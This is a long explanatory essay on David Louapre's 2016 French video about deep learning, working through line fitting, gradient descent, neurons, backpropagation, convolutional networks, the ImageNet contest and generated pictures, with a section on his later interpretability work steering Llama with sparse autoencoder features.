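# David Louapre's 2016 Science Étonnante explainer on deep learning

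## The 2016 video and its first example, a line through tree measurements

"Le deep learning" is a French popular-science video that introduces deep learning. The physicist David Louapre wrote and directed it in early 2016 for his YouTube channel, Science Étonnante. Pearltrees' *Le deep learning*, a page of saved links, lists it as episode 27. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a rule from examples instead of following one written by hand. Louapre starts with a very small case, a straight line through measurements of trees, and works up to networks that recognise pictures and generate new ones.

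The video's contents date it to a period of about ten weeks in early 2016. Louapre recommends Yann LeCun's inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in Paris. LeCun, a French pioneer of deep learning who then headed Facebook's AI laboratory, gave the lecture on 4 February 2016, according to the Collège de France's press release, *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016). Louapre also invites viewers to meet him at an event in Lyon on 16 April.

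In the video's description, Louapre links to a companion post on his blog and lists four research papers from 2014 and 2015. They cover the ImageNet picture-recognition contest, what the layers of a network respond to, automatic captions and computer-generated pictures. He lists no reference on how training works in general. The account below is based on an English translation of the video's transcript published by the French outreach site Pixees, so any quoted words are a translator's.

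Louapre came to the subject from physics. The publisher's sheet for *Le labo du jeu vidéo*, his Albin Michel book on the science in video games, describes him as a graduate of the École normale supérieure in Lyon with a doctorate in quantum gravity. He completed the doctorate at the Perimeter Institute, the Canadian centre for theoretical physics, and told the institute that he had hesitated between teaching and industrial research before choosing industry. He built the channel alongside that career. *What is called deep-learning*, the Pixees page for the video, describes him as a researcher in the materials industry who calls himself an R&D manager by day and a populariser by night. Ubisoft, the video-game company, hired him as scientific director in 2018, according to *Raphaël Granier de Cassagnac*, a CNRS Le Journal profile of a fellow physicist. *Alumni Stories* (Louapre, 2025) still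 listed him under Ubisoft's name in September 2025. He has since joined the AI company Hugging Face as a scientist and educator, and his profile there lists education and language models among his interests.

### The botanist's line

In Louapre's first example, a botanist records the diameter and height of every tree of one species in a forest, in a table with one row per tree. The botanist then plots the trees on a graph, with diameter along the bottom and height up the side, and draws a straight line through the dots, which lie roughly in a row. Louapre is interested in how the line can then be used to estimate the height of a new tree of the same species from its diameter. He uses the usual word for this, prediction, but immediately warns that it may be a poor choice, because the task is to guess a missing value rather than a future one.

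He then gives the same table to a computer. Two numbers, a and b, determine the straight line y = ax + b, where x is the diameter and y the height. The slope a is the extra height for each extra unit of diameter, and the intercept b is the height at which the line meets the vertical axis. Louapre imagines an algorithm that varies a and b until the line matches the cloud of dots. Numbers that the algorithm adjusts to fit the examples are the model's parameters, and Louapre pictures these two as knobs.

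Turning the knobs is training, which Louapre calls the learning phase. After it ends, the knobs stay fixed and the program uses only the equation, multiplying a new diameter by a and adding b to get a height.

The example also shows how narrow the program's contribution is. A person chose to measure diameter, supplied the correct height for every tree in the table and decided in advance that the rule would be a straight line. In training, the program does find a rule from the examples, but it chooses only among straight lines.

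Other French-speaking teachers have also started with a line. Fleuret (2019), in *Apprentissage et intelligence artificielle*, a set of slides for school pupils, used one relating blood pressure to age. He described the fundamental idea of machine learning as adjusting a program's parameters so that it works on examples, then moved directly to a deep model that labels a picture "dog". Parouty (2019), of the SIMaP laboratory in Grenoble, began his slides on machine learning with linear regression, the standard name for fitting a line to data. A line is a sound choice because a viewer can see the whole model on one graph, and everything Louapre says about the two knobs remains true when there are millions of them.

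### How the algorithm turns the knobs

Louapre does not explain how the algorithm finds the right positions. In the transcript it turns the knobs "until it finds the best straight line", and he never uses the term gradient descent. *Gradient Descent into madness* (2021), a lay explainer with a joke data set on the size and violence of ducks, draws the same sort of line and then stops at this point: "here's the hard question: how do I get m and b?" (m is the slope).

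Three invented trees, with diameters of 1, 2 and 3 decimetres and heights of 5, 8 and 11 metres, are enough to answer it. Both knobs start at zero, so the line lies flat along the bottom of the graph and the program estimates a height of zero for every tree.

The algorithm first needs a measure of how badly this line fits. The error for each tree is the estimated height minus the true height. Squaring the three errors and averaging them gives the mean squared error, a common choice of loss. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers.

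| Diameter x | Height y | Estimate | Error | Error squared | Error times x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 25 | −5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 64 | −16 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | −11 | 121 | −33 |
| Sum | | | −24 | 210 | −54 |

The loss is 210 / 3 = 70. Squaring keeps errors above and below the line from cancelling out and makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The loss is in square metres, so its square root is easier to picture, and it means the line misses by about 8.4 metres on a typical tree.

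Next, the algorithm determines which way to turn each knob. If a rises by a tiny amount while b stays fixed, each estimate rises by that amount times the tree's diameter, x. The loss therefore changes at a rate of twice the average of error times x, which here is 2 × (−54) / 3 = −36. Raising b lifts every estimate equally, so its rate is twice the average error, 2 × (−24) / 3 = −16. The pair (−36, −16) is the gradient of the loss. The minus signs mean that the loss falls when either knob is turned up, and the sizes show how steeply. For instance, turning a from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.36.

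The rest is short. Exo7's *Descente de gradient*, part of a French mathematics course, sums up the method in a sentence: the vector opposite to the gradient points towards smaller values of the function, so take a step that way and start again. The length of the step depends on a number that the programmer sets, the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05 the first step is

new a = 0 − 0.05 × (−36) = 1.8

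new b = 0 − 0.05 × (−16) = 0.8

The line y = 1.8x + 0.8 gives heights of 2.6, 4.4 and 6.2 metres for the three trees. The errors shrink to −2.4, −3.6 and −4.8, their squares are 5.76, 12.96 and 23.04, and the loss is 13.92. One step has cut the loss by four fifths, and the typical error is down to 3.7 metres. The algorithm then computes the gradient at the new position and takes another step.

| Steps taken | a | b | Loss |
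|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 13.92 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.16 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3.22 | 1.49 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 1.83 | 0.004 |

The three trees lie exactly on the line y = 3x + 2, so the knobs should end at 3 for the slope and 2 for b. The best setting of each knob depends on the other. The slope passes 3 within a few steps and then drifts back, because a line that is slightly too steep compensates while b is too low. A model can predict well before its parameters have settled, at least on cases like those it trained on. After ten steps, b is still a quarter below its correct value, yet for a tree 2.5 decimetres across the program estimates 9.55 metres, when the exact line gives 9.5.

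The learning rate also matters. At 0.2 instead of 0.05, the first step from zero puts a at 7.2 and b at 3.2, and the loss rises from 70 to about 104. The step is in the right direction, but it is so large that the line overshoots the tree measurements. Further steps at that rate increase the loss even more.

### What the knobs convey and what they leave out

Fitting a straight line doesn't require a search. A formula more than two centuries old directly gives the line with the smallest mean squared error, and for the three trees it returns 3 and 2. Louapre doesn't mention the formula. His algorithm searches instead, which was the better choice for a video on deep learning because no such formula exists for the networks he covers later. *Introduction au Deep Learning*, a set of French course notes, describes the aim of training as finding parameter values that are "suffisamment bonnes" (good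 enough) given the observed data, usually by gradient descent. For a network, that description is more accurate than the word "best" in the video's transcript.

The knobs separate the fixed form of the equation from the numbers that training can change. They also show that a trained model is an equation with particular numbers in it, and that the knobs stop turning before the model starts predicting. Louapre uses the number of knobs as a rough measure of complexity for the rest of the video, from a line with two to a large network with millions.

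Louapre never says what finding the right knob positions involves, however, so a viewer could reasonably think that the algorithm tries positions at random, or tries all of them. That would work with two knobs, since a hundred settings for each makes 10,000 lines, which a computer can compare in an instant. But ten knobs with a hundred settings each already make 10²⁰ combinations, and no computer will ever search through the combinations of a million knobs. Gradient descent avoids the search because one calculation gives the direction for every knob at once. Without that explanation, viewers have to take on trust both the claim that a program can set millions of parameters and Louapre's later remark that adding knobs makes the right positions hard to find.

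The best settings for the knobs also depend on the loss, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the botanist measures five trees with diameters of 1 to 5 decimetres, all on the line y = 3x + 2, but writes down 27 metres instead of 17 for the height of the last one. The line with the smallest mean squared error is now y = 5x − 2. If the loss were the average size of the errors, without squaring, the best line would still be y = 3x + 2, and the bad entry would have no effect on it. The video doesn't specify a loss and only presents a line that matches the dots.

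I don't think Louapre should have put partial derivatives into a short video for the public, but he could have said in one sentence that the algorithm repeatedly measures how wrong the line is and moves each knob a little in the direction that makes it less wrong. Longer introductions do cover the subject. éduscol STI's *Introduction à l’apprentissage profond*, on a French education site for technology teachers, has a chapter on training a network that starts with minimising a cost, another name for the loss, and then covers gradient descent.

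Louapre also says little about how far the line can be trusted. He speaks of extrapolating to cases the algorithm has never seen, which covers two different situations. A new tree 2.5 decimetres across falls between trees that the botanist measured, so the estimate of 9.5 metres is reasonable. For a trunk two metres across, the same equation gives a height of 62 metres, but nothing in the table supports that figure, and trees do not keep gaining height at a constant rate as they thicken. The program gives no sign that the second estimate is much less reliable.

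Louapre instead points out that the line takes in only one number and gives out only one. He names three tasks that need many inputs and a more complicated relation between input and output than a slope and an intercept can express. Facebook's news feed ranks posts by who wrote them, when, and on what subject, among other things. A bank's fraud check uses the nature, place and amount of a card payment. Image recognition needs an entire picture as input. For such tasks, he replaces the line with the artificial neuron.

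## Artificial neurons, layered networks and the black box

Like the botanist's line, an artificial neuron turns inputs into an output, but it can take in many numbers at once. In the Pixees transcript, Louapre describes one with three inputs. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It outputs 1 if the total is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The three weights and the threshold are the neuron's knobs.

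Louapre gives no numbers for his example of a bank's fraud check, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the three inputs record whether a payment comes from abroad, whether the customer has used the shop before and whether the amount is unusually large, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are 2, −1 and 1, the threshold is 1.5, and an output of 1 means an alert.

| Payment | Inputs | Weighted sum | Output |
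|---|---|---|---|
| Large, from abroad, at a new shop | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Large, at home, at a familiar shop | (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |

### Why training needs a smoother neuron

Gradient descent cannot train this neuron. Suppose the payment from abroad was genuine, so the alert was a mistake and the output should have been 0. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.01 lifts the sum to 3.01, but the output stays at 1, as it does if the weight is lowered to 1.99. Because the loss doesn't change, its gradient is zero and the algorithm leaves the weight at 2. The output drops to 0 only when the weight falls to 0.5, which is too far from 2 to affect the gradient there.

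The usual repair is to replace the sudden jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold

For the payment from abroad, z is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the output is about 0.818. With the first weight at 2.01, z is 1.51 and the output is about 0.819. This small increase is enough to determine which way to adjust the weight. The right answer here is 0, so the algorithm should lower it.

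*Introduction au Deep Learning* uses this more general kind of neuron from the start. In the course notes, a neuron adds a bias to the weighted sum, then applies an activation function such as the sigmoid. The bias is the threshold with its sign reversed. The glossary that accompanies Louapre's video on Pixees also describes a neuron's output as "rather high or low", which allows for graded values.

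In the late 1950s, researchers trained individual threshold neurons using a rule that adjusts the weights after each wrong answer. But the rule requires the neuron's correct output, and nobody knows what that is for a neuron in the middle of a network.

### What stacking neurons makes possible

Louapre says that one neuron alone cannot express complex relationships, and a small example supports this. Suppose the bank wants an alert when the customer's card is abroad but their phone is not, or the other way round. No combination of weights and threshold can do this. The card alone must trigger an alert, so its weight has to be above the threshold, and so does the phone's. With both at home, the sum is 0 and there should be no alert, so the threshold cannot be negative. The two weights together must then also exceed the threshold, so a customer on holiday with both card and phone abroad sets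 off an unwanted alert.

Three neurons can raise an alert when only one of the customer's card and phone is abroad. The first responds if at least one of the two is abroad (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5). The second responds only if both are (same weights, threshold 1.5). The third takes those two outputs as its inputs, with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. When the customer is on holiday abroad with both card and phone, the third neuron's sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no alert.

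Training a stacked network requires working out how a weight in an early layer affects the final error. The method is backpropagation, which the transcript does not name. Suppose the sigmoid neuron above, with its output of 0.818, feeds a second sigmoid neuron through a weight of 2, and the second neuron has a threshold of 1. The final output is 0.654, and this time the right answer is 1. Backpropagation starts from the squared error and works backwards, calculating how fast each quantity changes with the one before it. The loss changes at a rate of −0.693 with the final output, which changes at a rate of 0.226 with the second neuron's sum. That sum changes at a rate of 2, the connecting weight, with the first neuron's output, which changes at a rate of 0.149 with its own sum. The first neuron's sum changes at a rate of 1 with the first weight, because the first input is 1. Multiplying the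 five rates gives −0.047, so raising the first weight a little lowers the loss. The algorithm reuses each intermediate product for all the weights further back, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every adjustable parameter in the network. In *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe backpropagation as indicating how a machine should change the parameters of each layer.

Louapre adds that by piling up neurons we can create "functions as complex as we want". The universal approximation theorem supports this claim. In the version given in *Introduction au Deep Learning*, a network with one layer of sigmoid neurons between its inputs and its output can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as one likes. For a single input, such as a tree's diameter, a compact set can be any range with a definite start and end.

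Threshold neurons show roughly why this works. If one neuron switches on above a diameter of 2 decimetres and another above 3, subtracting the second output from the first gives 1 between those diameters and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the result by 8 makes a block 8 metres high. A row of such blocks of different heights can follow any curve, including one that levels off as trees thicken, and narrower blocks follow it more closely. Sigmoid neurons with very large weights behave almost like switches, so they can build the same blocks.

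The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the weights. According to the course notes, it also doesn't give the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy, and nothing guarantees that training will find the good solution. The theorem applies only within the chosen range, and outside it a network can be as badly wrong as the botanist's line.

Louapre is therefore right about what networks can represent, but he says that with too many neurons, finding the right positions for all the knobs becomes practically impossible. That is why people often stop at three layers: the inputs, one intermediate layer and the output. The number of knobs does grow quickly. According to the notes, a network with 10 inputs, 20 intermediate neurons and 3 outputs has 283 parameters, and doubling all three numbers would bring the total to 1,086.

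Depth also makes sigmoid networks harder to train, even when they have few neurons, a problem the video doesn't mention. Each sigmoid layer multiplies the error passing back through it by the slope of the curve, which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, ten layers shrink the error to less than a millionth of its original size, and the earliest layers hardly learn. According to the notes, the most common activation function today is ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Its slope is 1 for positive sums, so it does not shrink the error in the same way. The notes also report that, in practice, several intermediate layers need fewer parameters than one wide layer for the same accuracy, so stopping at three layers was a disadvantage. Louapre returns to deeper networks when he feeds them raw pictures.

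### The comparison with the brain

Louapre introduces the artificial neuron as a rough imitation of a real one. A biological neuron receives electrical signals from other neurons and, depending on those signals, either sends one along its axon or stays silent. The artificial neuron's output of 0 or 1 imitates this behavior. Later he says that training seems quite similar to synaptic plasticity, the change in the strength of connections between neurons when we learn. He adds that a neural network is a mathematical construct inspired by the brain and is not meant as a model of it.

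Caution about comparing artificial networks to the brain is justified, although both store what they have learned in the strength of many connections. The brain also grows and removes connections, whereas ordinary training only adjusts the ones a programmer has set up. Backpropagation sends a precise error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, and neuroscientists still debate whether the brain does anything comparable.

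The transcript also misstates the number of connections in the brain. It gives around 100 billion neurons with several thousand synapses each, but concludes that there are "about a million to a billion connections". Even a billion would be only one connection for every hundred neurons. Exo7's *Annexe*, an appendix to the French mathematics course, gives 80 to 100 billion neurons, each linked on average to 10,000 others, which makes about a million billion connections, or 10¹⁵. Louapre probably said "un million de milliards" (a million billion), and the translator misread it as a range.

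### The black box and the Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre says neural networks have one disadvantage compared with the straight line, which is that once training has set all the knobs, the resulting function is complicated and hard to interpret. This is why people sometimes call a network a black box. In general, he says, "as long as the neural network gives the right answer, we're happy".

Anyone with the trained network can read every weight in the black box, but a weight on its own means very little, unlike the slope of the botanist's line. In a network with 20 intermediate neurons, swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged. The 20 can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

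Almost ten years later, Louapre was working on this problem himself. In his slides *An Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, he gives "Safety & Curiosity" as the motives for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is doing from its internal workings. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concepts in patterns across many neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rewrite the numbers inside a layer, its activations, as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea.

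Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, used such a feature to make a language model bring up the Eiffel Tower whatever the question. He was trying to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a version of the AI company Anthropic's model that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge and stayed online for only 24 hours in May 2024. His model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters and 32 layers. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, he found one labelled "Eiffel Tower" among the 131,072 for layer 15. While the model generated its answers, he added the feature's pattern to that layer's activations:

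x → x + αv

Here x is the layer's activations, v is the pattern scaled to a length of 1, and α is the strength of the push. This technique, called steering, changes the activations but not the model's parameters.

The right strength was hard to find. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its answers got worse. Above 10, it produced strings like "E E E E E". The best value was 8.5, a little over half the typical size of the layer's activations. However, no value suited every question. When asked who it was, the model answered as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

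Louapre had another language model score each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. He combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. He took the method from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which steering with autoencoders had done badly. For comparison, he told an unmodified model to mention the tower in every response.

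Over 400 test questions, steering had an average combined score of 0.44 and the plain instruction 1.67. The steered answers averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Any answer without a zero on these three measures gets a combined score of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that more than half of the steered answers failed completely on at least one of them.

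Holding the feature at a fixed level, instead of adding to its existing level, produced more references to the tower without hurting fluency. Penalising repeated words and making word choice less random reduced the loops. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once helped only slightly, perhaps because they were redundant. Even with these changes, a plain instruction worked better than steering.

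Tuning the strengths of several features posed the same problem as the threshold neuron. The scores move in steps, so a small change in strength usually leaves them unchanged and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. As with the sigmoid, Louapre's solution was a smooth function. He fitted it to the noisy results he had so far and used it to choose which strengths to try next.

### How far to trust the labels

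*The Eiffel Tower Llama* covers one concept in one model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested the same kind of tool more widely, using a different set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and the basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

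Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and so also to coffins. When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Five coffee features in layer 18 had different descriptions, but the researchers could not tell them apart by testing words chosen to fit each description.

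Steering was also erratic. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at low strength, and to tennis only at double that strength. This is weaker evidence than the coffin case, because the researchers kept the same random seed throughout, and a small disturbance can switch a model from one likely word to another. The coffin result appears both in what activates the feature and in what happens when it is suppressed. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to expose problems and did not estimate how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for a tool meant for safety, and that researchers should focus on reliably predicting and controlling model outputs.

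Better labels do help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Steering Google's Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute, though prompting still did better. They describe steering as controlled damage to a model, which limits its use in products. But steering can test a label. If turning up a "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label has some causal support.

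Prompting no longer outperforms steering in every comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Steering worked better than a written instruction for most of them, although steering too strongly still made the text less fluent. Morise's method selects features by how often they are active in sample texts, without anyone needing to know what they mean.

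## Recognising vehicles, the ImageNet contest and invented pictures

Louapre's main example is a program that works out whether a picture shows a car, a bus, a train or a bike. In the Pixees transcript, he starts with the size of the input. A small greyscale photo of 400 by 400 pixels supplies 160,000 numbers. If the middle layer has 100 neurons, each with a weight for every pixel, the network already needs 16 million weights. A colour photo has three numbers per pixel, so it needs 48 million.

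The older remedy was to make the input smaller. An expert chose features that help to tell vehicles apart, an ordinary program measured them in each picture, and a small network did the rest. Louapre suggests the number of visible wheels, the ratio of width to height, the main colour, and the number and shape of the window panes. Here are some invented measurements for vehicles seen from the side:

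| Vehicle | Visible wheels | Width / height | Panes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4.0 | 9 |
| Bike | 2 | 1.7 | 0 |

With three inputs instead of 160,000, the same 100 neurons need only 300 weights. But the wheel count is useless from this angle, and the expert has to know that panes work better and write a program to find them in a photo, which is a recognition problem in itself. Louapre concludes that whoever designs the features does most of the intelligent work.

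Real systems used less intuitive features than Louapre's. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best program of 2010 used SIFT and LBP, two standard methods for describing the edges and fine patterns in small patches of a picture. The program passed these descriptions to a support vector machine, a classifier that is not a neural network. Experts had still designed the methods by hand, so Louapre's contrast with deep learning holds. Deep learning gives the raw picture to a network with many layers, and training adjusts the early layers until they produce useful features.

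### Convolution

Using raw pictures as input brings back the problem of the 16 million weights. Louapre says only that deep networks have "particular structures that work well". The most important of these for pictures is convolution, which he doesn't name.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position of a three-by-three filter, the program multiplies each of the nine pixels underneath by the matching weight and adds up the results. If every row of the filter is (−1, 0, 1), a patch of even brightness gives 0. A patch whose rows are (0, 0, 1), dark on the left and bright on the right, gives 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and its outputs form a map of where they are. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance to look for edges.

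One hundred filters of seven by seven pixels need 4,900 weights on a greyscale picture, while 100 fully connected neurons need 16 million. The filters also work anywhere in the picture, whereas a fully connected network that has learned to recognise a wheel in the bottom left corner must learn to recognise it again in the bottom right.

Most such networks then apply pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area of the map. This shrinks the map and makes the exact position of an edge less important. The next layer slides its own filters over the first layer's maps and can combine edges into corners, and later layers can combine those into larger parts. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network whose five convolutional layers reduce a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture to 9,216 numbers. Ordinary fully connected layers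 then choose among 1,000 categories. These last layers still need many weights, with almost 38 million used to connect the 9,216 numbers to 4,096 neurons.

### The 2012 contest

Louapre's evidence that deep learning works is the yearly ImageNet contest. Each program gives five guesses for every test picture, and the picture counts as an error if the right category is not among them. Russakovsky and colleagues list these winning results:

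| Year | Winning error | Training pictures | Winner's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 1,261,406 | Hand-made |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1,229,413 | Hand-made |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 1,281,167 | Learned |

The 2012 runner-up, which used hand-made features, had an error of 26.2%.

Louapre says that a deep learning algorithm won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but he doesn't name its creators, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The only deep learning pioneer he names is LeCun, who he says became a superstar after the contest.

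*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and rule-based AI, quotes a vision researcher's account of the announcement that October. Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room and did not understand a question about whether the model still worked if the image moved. LeCun got up from the back to answer it. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, asked him whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. The researcher was speaking more than five years later and gave the network 100 million parameters instead of 60 million, so the dialogue may not be exact either. The account still shows why a French telling might centre on LeCun, and how much such a telling omits if it leaves out the Toronto team.

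Louapre is too bleak when he says that only a few people kept working on deep learning for two decades, while everyone else thought it would never work. Cardon and colleagues found that work on neural networks had overtaken rule-based AI in scientific publications by the mid-1990s, although their count includes shallow networks. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, the slides for the lecture that Louapre recommends, LeCun describes a convolutional network that banks used from 1996 to read cheques. He estimates that it processed 10 to 20% of all cheques written in the United States in the early 2000s.

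### Were the data the real reason?

Louapre attributes the sudden success to better algorithms and network structures, graphics processors and the availability of data, which he calls "the real reason". He describes ImageNet as a collection of more than 15 million pictures, but the contest used less than a tenth of them. Data alone cannot explain the jump in accuracy, because the training set grew by only 4% between 2011 and 2012, and the runner-up had the same pictures but an error rate about ten points higher. The Toronto team also entered a version trained with extra ImageNet pictures, which lowered its error rate from 16.4% to 15.3%.

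Over a longer period, the evidence that data mattered is much stronger. In the mid-2000s, convolutional networks did slightly worse than traditional methods on a collection with 30 training pictures per category. LeCun blames this on small data sets and slow computers. The 2012 contest supplied at least 732 pictures per category, enough to train a much larger network.

Fast hardware was just as necessary. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network, a close relative of the 2012 winner, in about 12 days on one graphics processor. LeCun says such processors perform more than a trillion operations a second, while the board that ran his 1993 demonstration performed 20 million. At the board's speed, the same training would have taken more than 1,600 years.

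The basic structure was the oldest of the three ingredients, since LeCun had published convolutional networks in 1989. The Toronto team added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Structure clearly mattered after 2012, because a deeper and more efficient network cut the winning error to 6.7% in 2014 with the same training set. Faster processors may also have helped. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an error of 3.57% for 2015, already below a trained human's roughly 5%, and 2.25% for 2017, the classification contest's last year.

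Louapre therefore names the right three causes, but data should be ranked first only in a comparison with earlier decades. Two contests had already used the large data set before 2012, and the new development that year was a deep network that could take advantage of it.

### Does the network discover the wheel?

Louapre says in the video that the algorithm would discover the concept of a wheel, and its importance for classifying vehicles, "without any help". Nobody told the network about wheels, but it did have help from people who labelled which pictures showed cars. For each ImageNet picture, paid workers voted on whether it showed a given object.

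Zeiler and Fergus studied what the intermediate layers of such a network learn. They took a strong response in one layer and traced it back through the network to the pixels that had caused it. The second layer responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs. Tracing one fifth-layer feature back to the pixels showed that it responded to the grass in the background of pictures that otherwise seemed to have nothing in common.

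They also slid a grey square across pictures to find out which parts the network's answer depended on. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the right answer most. This is a single example, but it supports Louapre's claim directly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported wheel detectors in the network that won the 2014 contest, and connections that build a car detector from wheels and windows. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so the features do not always match the ones an expert would list.

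Finding a wheel detector in a network doesn't show how much the final answer depends on it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. One network classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Across 1,280 such pictures, counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, the 2012 winner's network 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a version of the 2015 winner, 22.1%.

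Networks could often classify the contest's pictures without using shape. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to patches of nine by nine pixels still had the right category among its five guesses 70% of the time. It could not have recognised a car by putting together its wheels and windows. When they retrained ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless, the share of its answers based on shape rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures.

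Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. In the mixed pictures, the borrowed texture also fills the background and carries pieces of shape with it, which gives it an unfair advantage. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy survived:

| Change to the picture | ResNet-50, basic training | People |
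|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed away | 80% | – |
| Cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled | 83% | – |
| Cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled | 28% | 76% |

The finer shuffle breaks up small parts, so this network relied mainly on local shape. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy. A wheel is a local shape, so these results fit Louapre's example better than Geirhos and colleagues' results do. However, Burgert and colleagues did not test wheels separately. They also chose most of their pictures from those that a ResNet-50 recognised most confidently, which may have made the networks' results look better.

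Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they identified the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. A ratio between two low numbers is not very informative, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still reports a preference for texture in standard networks and a shift towards shape when training includes language. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also reports a shift towards shape with a different training method, but cautions that a preference for one cue in this test doesn't prove that a network relies on it.

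The evidence supports a weaker version of Louapre's claim. Networks learn wheel detectors that nobody designed, and wheels can affect their answers. But training reinforces any feature that separates the categories, including grass and fur, and none of these experiments shows that a network has a concept of a wheel in the sense of knowing what one is for.

### Invented bedrooms and Deep Dream

Louapre finds making new pictures the most interesting application. He shows invented bedrooms, chairs, manga characters and album covers, and explains that a network can run the other way around, with a few numbers as input and a picture as output. This describes the input and output correctly but not the training. There is no right answer to compare a generated bedroom with, so the kind of loss used in the botanist example does not work here.

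Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, solved this by training two networks against each other. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The discriminator receives either that picture or a real photo of a bedroom and estimates the probability, D, that it is real. In the usual form of the method, the losses are

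discriminator: −ln D(real) − ln(1 − D(invented))

generator: −ln D(invented)

If the discriminator gives a real photo a score of 0.9 and an invented one 0.2, its loss is 0.33 and the generator's is 1.61. Backpropagation through the discriminator is used to work out how to change the generator's weights so that the invented picture scores higher. If that score rises to 0.5, the generator's loss falls to 0.69 and the discriminator's rises to 0.80. The discriminator then trains to detect the remaining differences between invented and real pictures, and the two networks keep training in turn.

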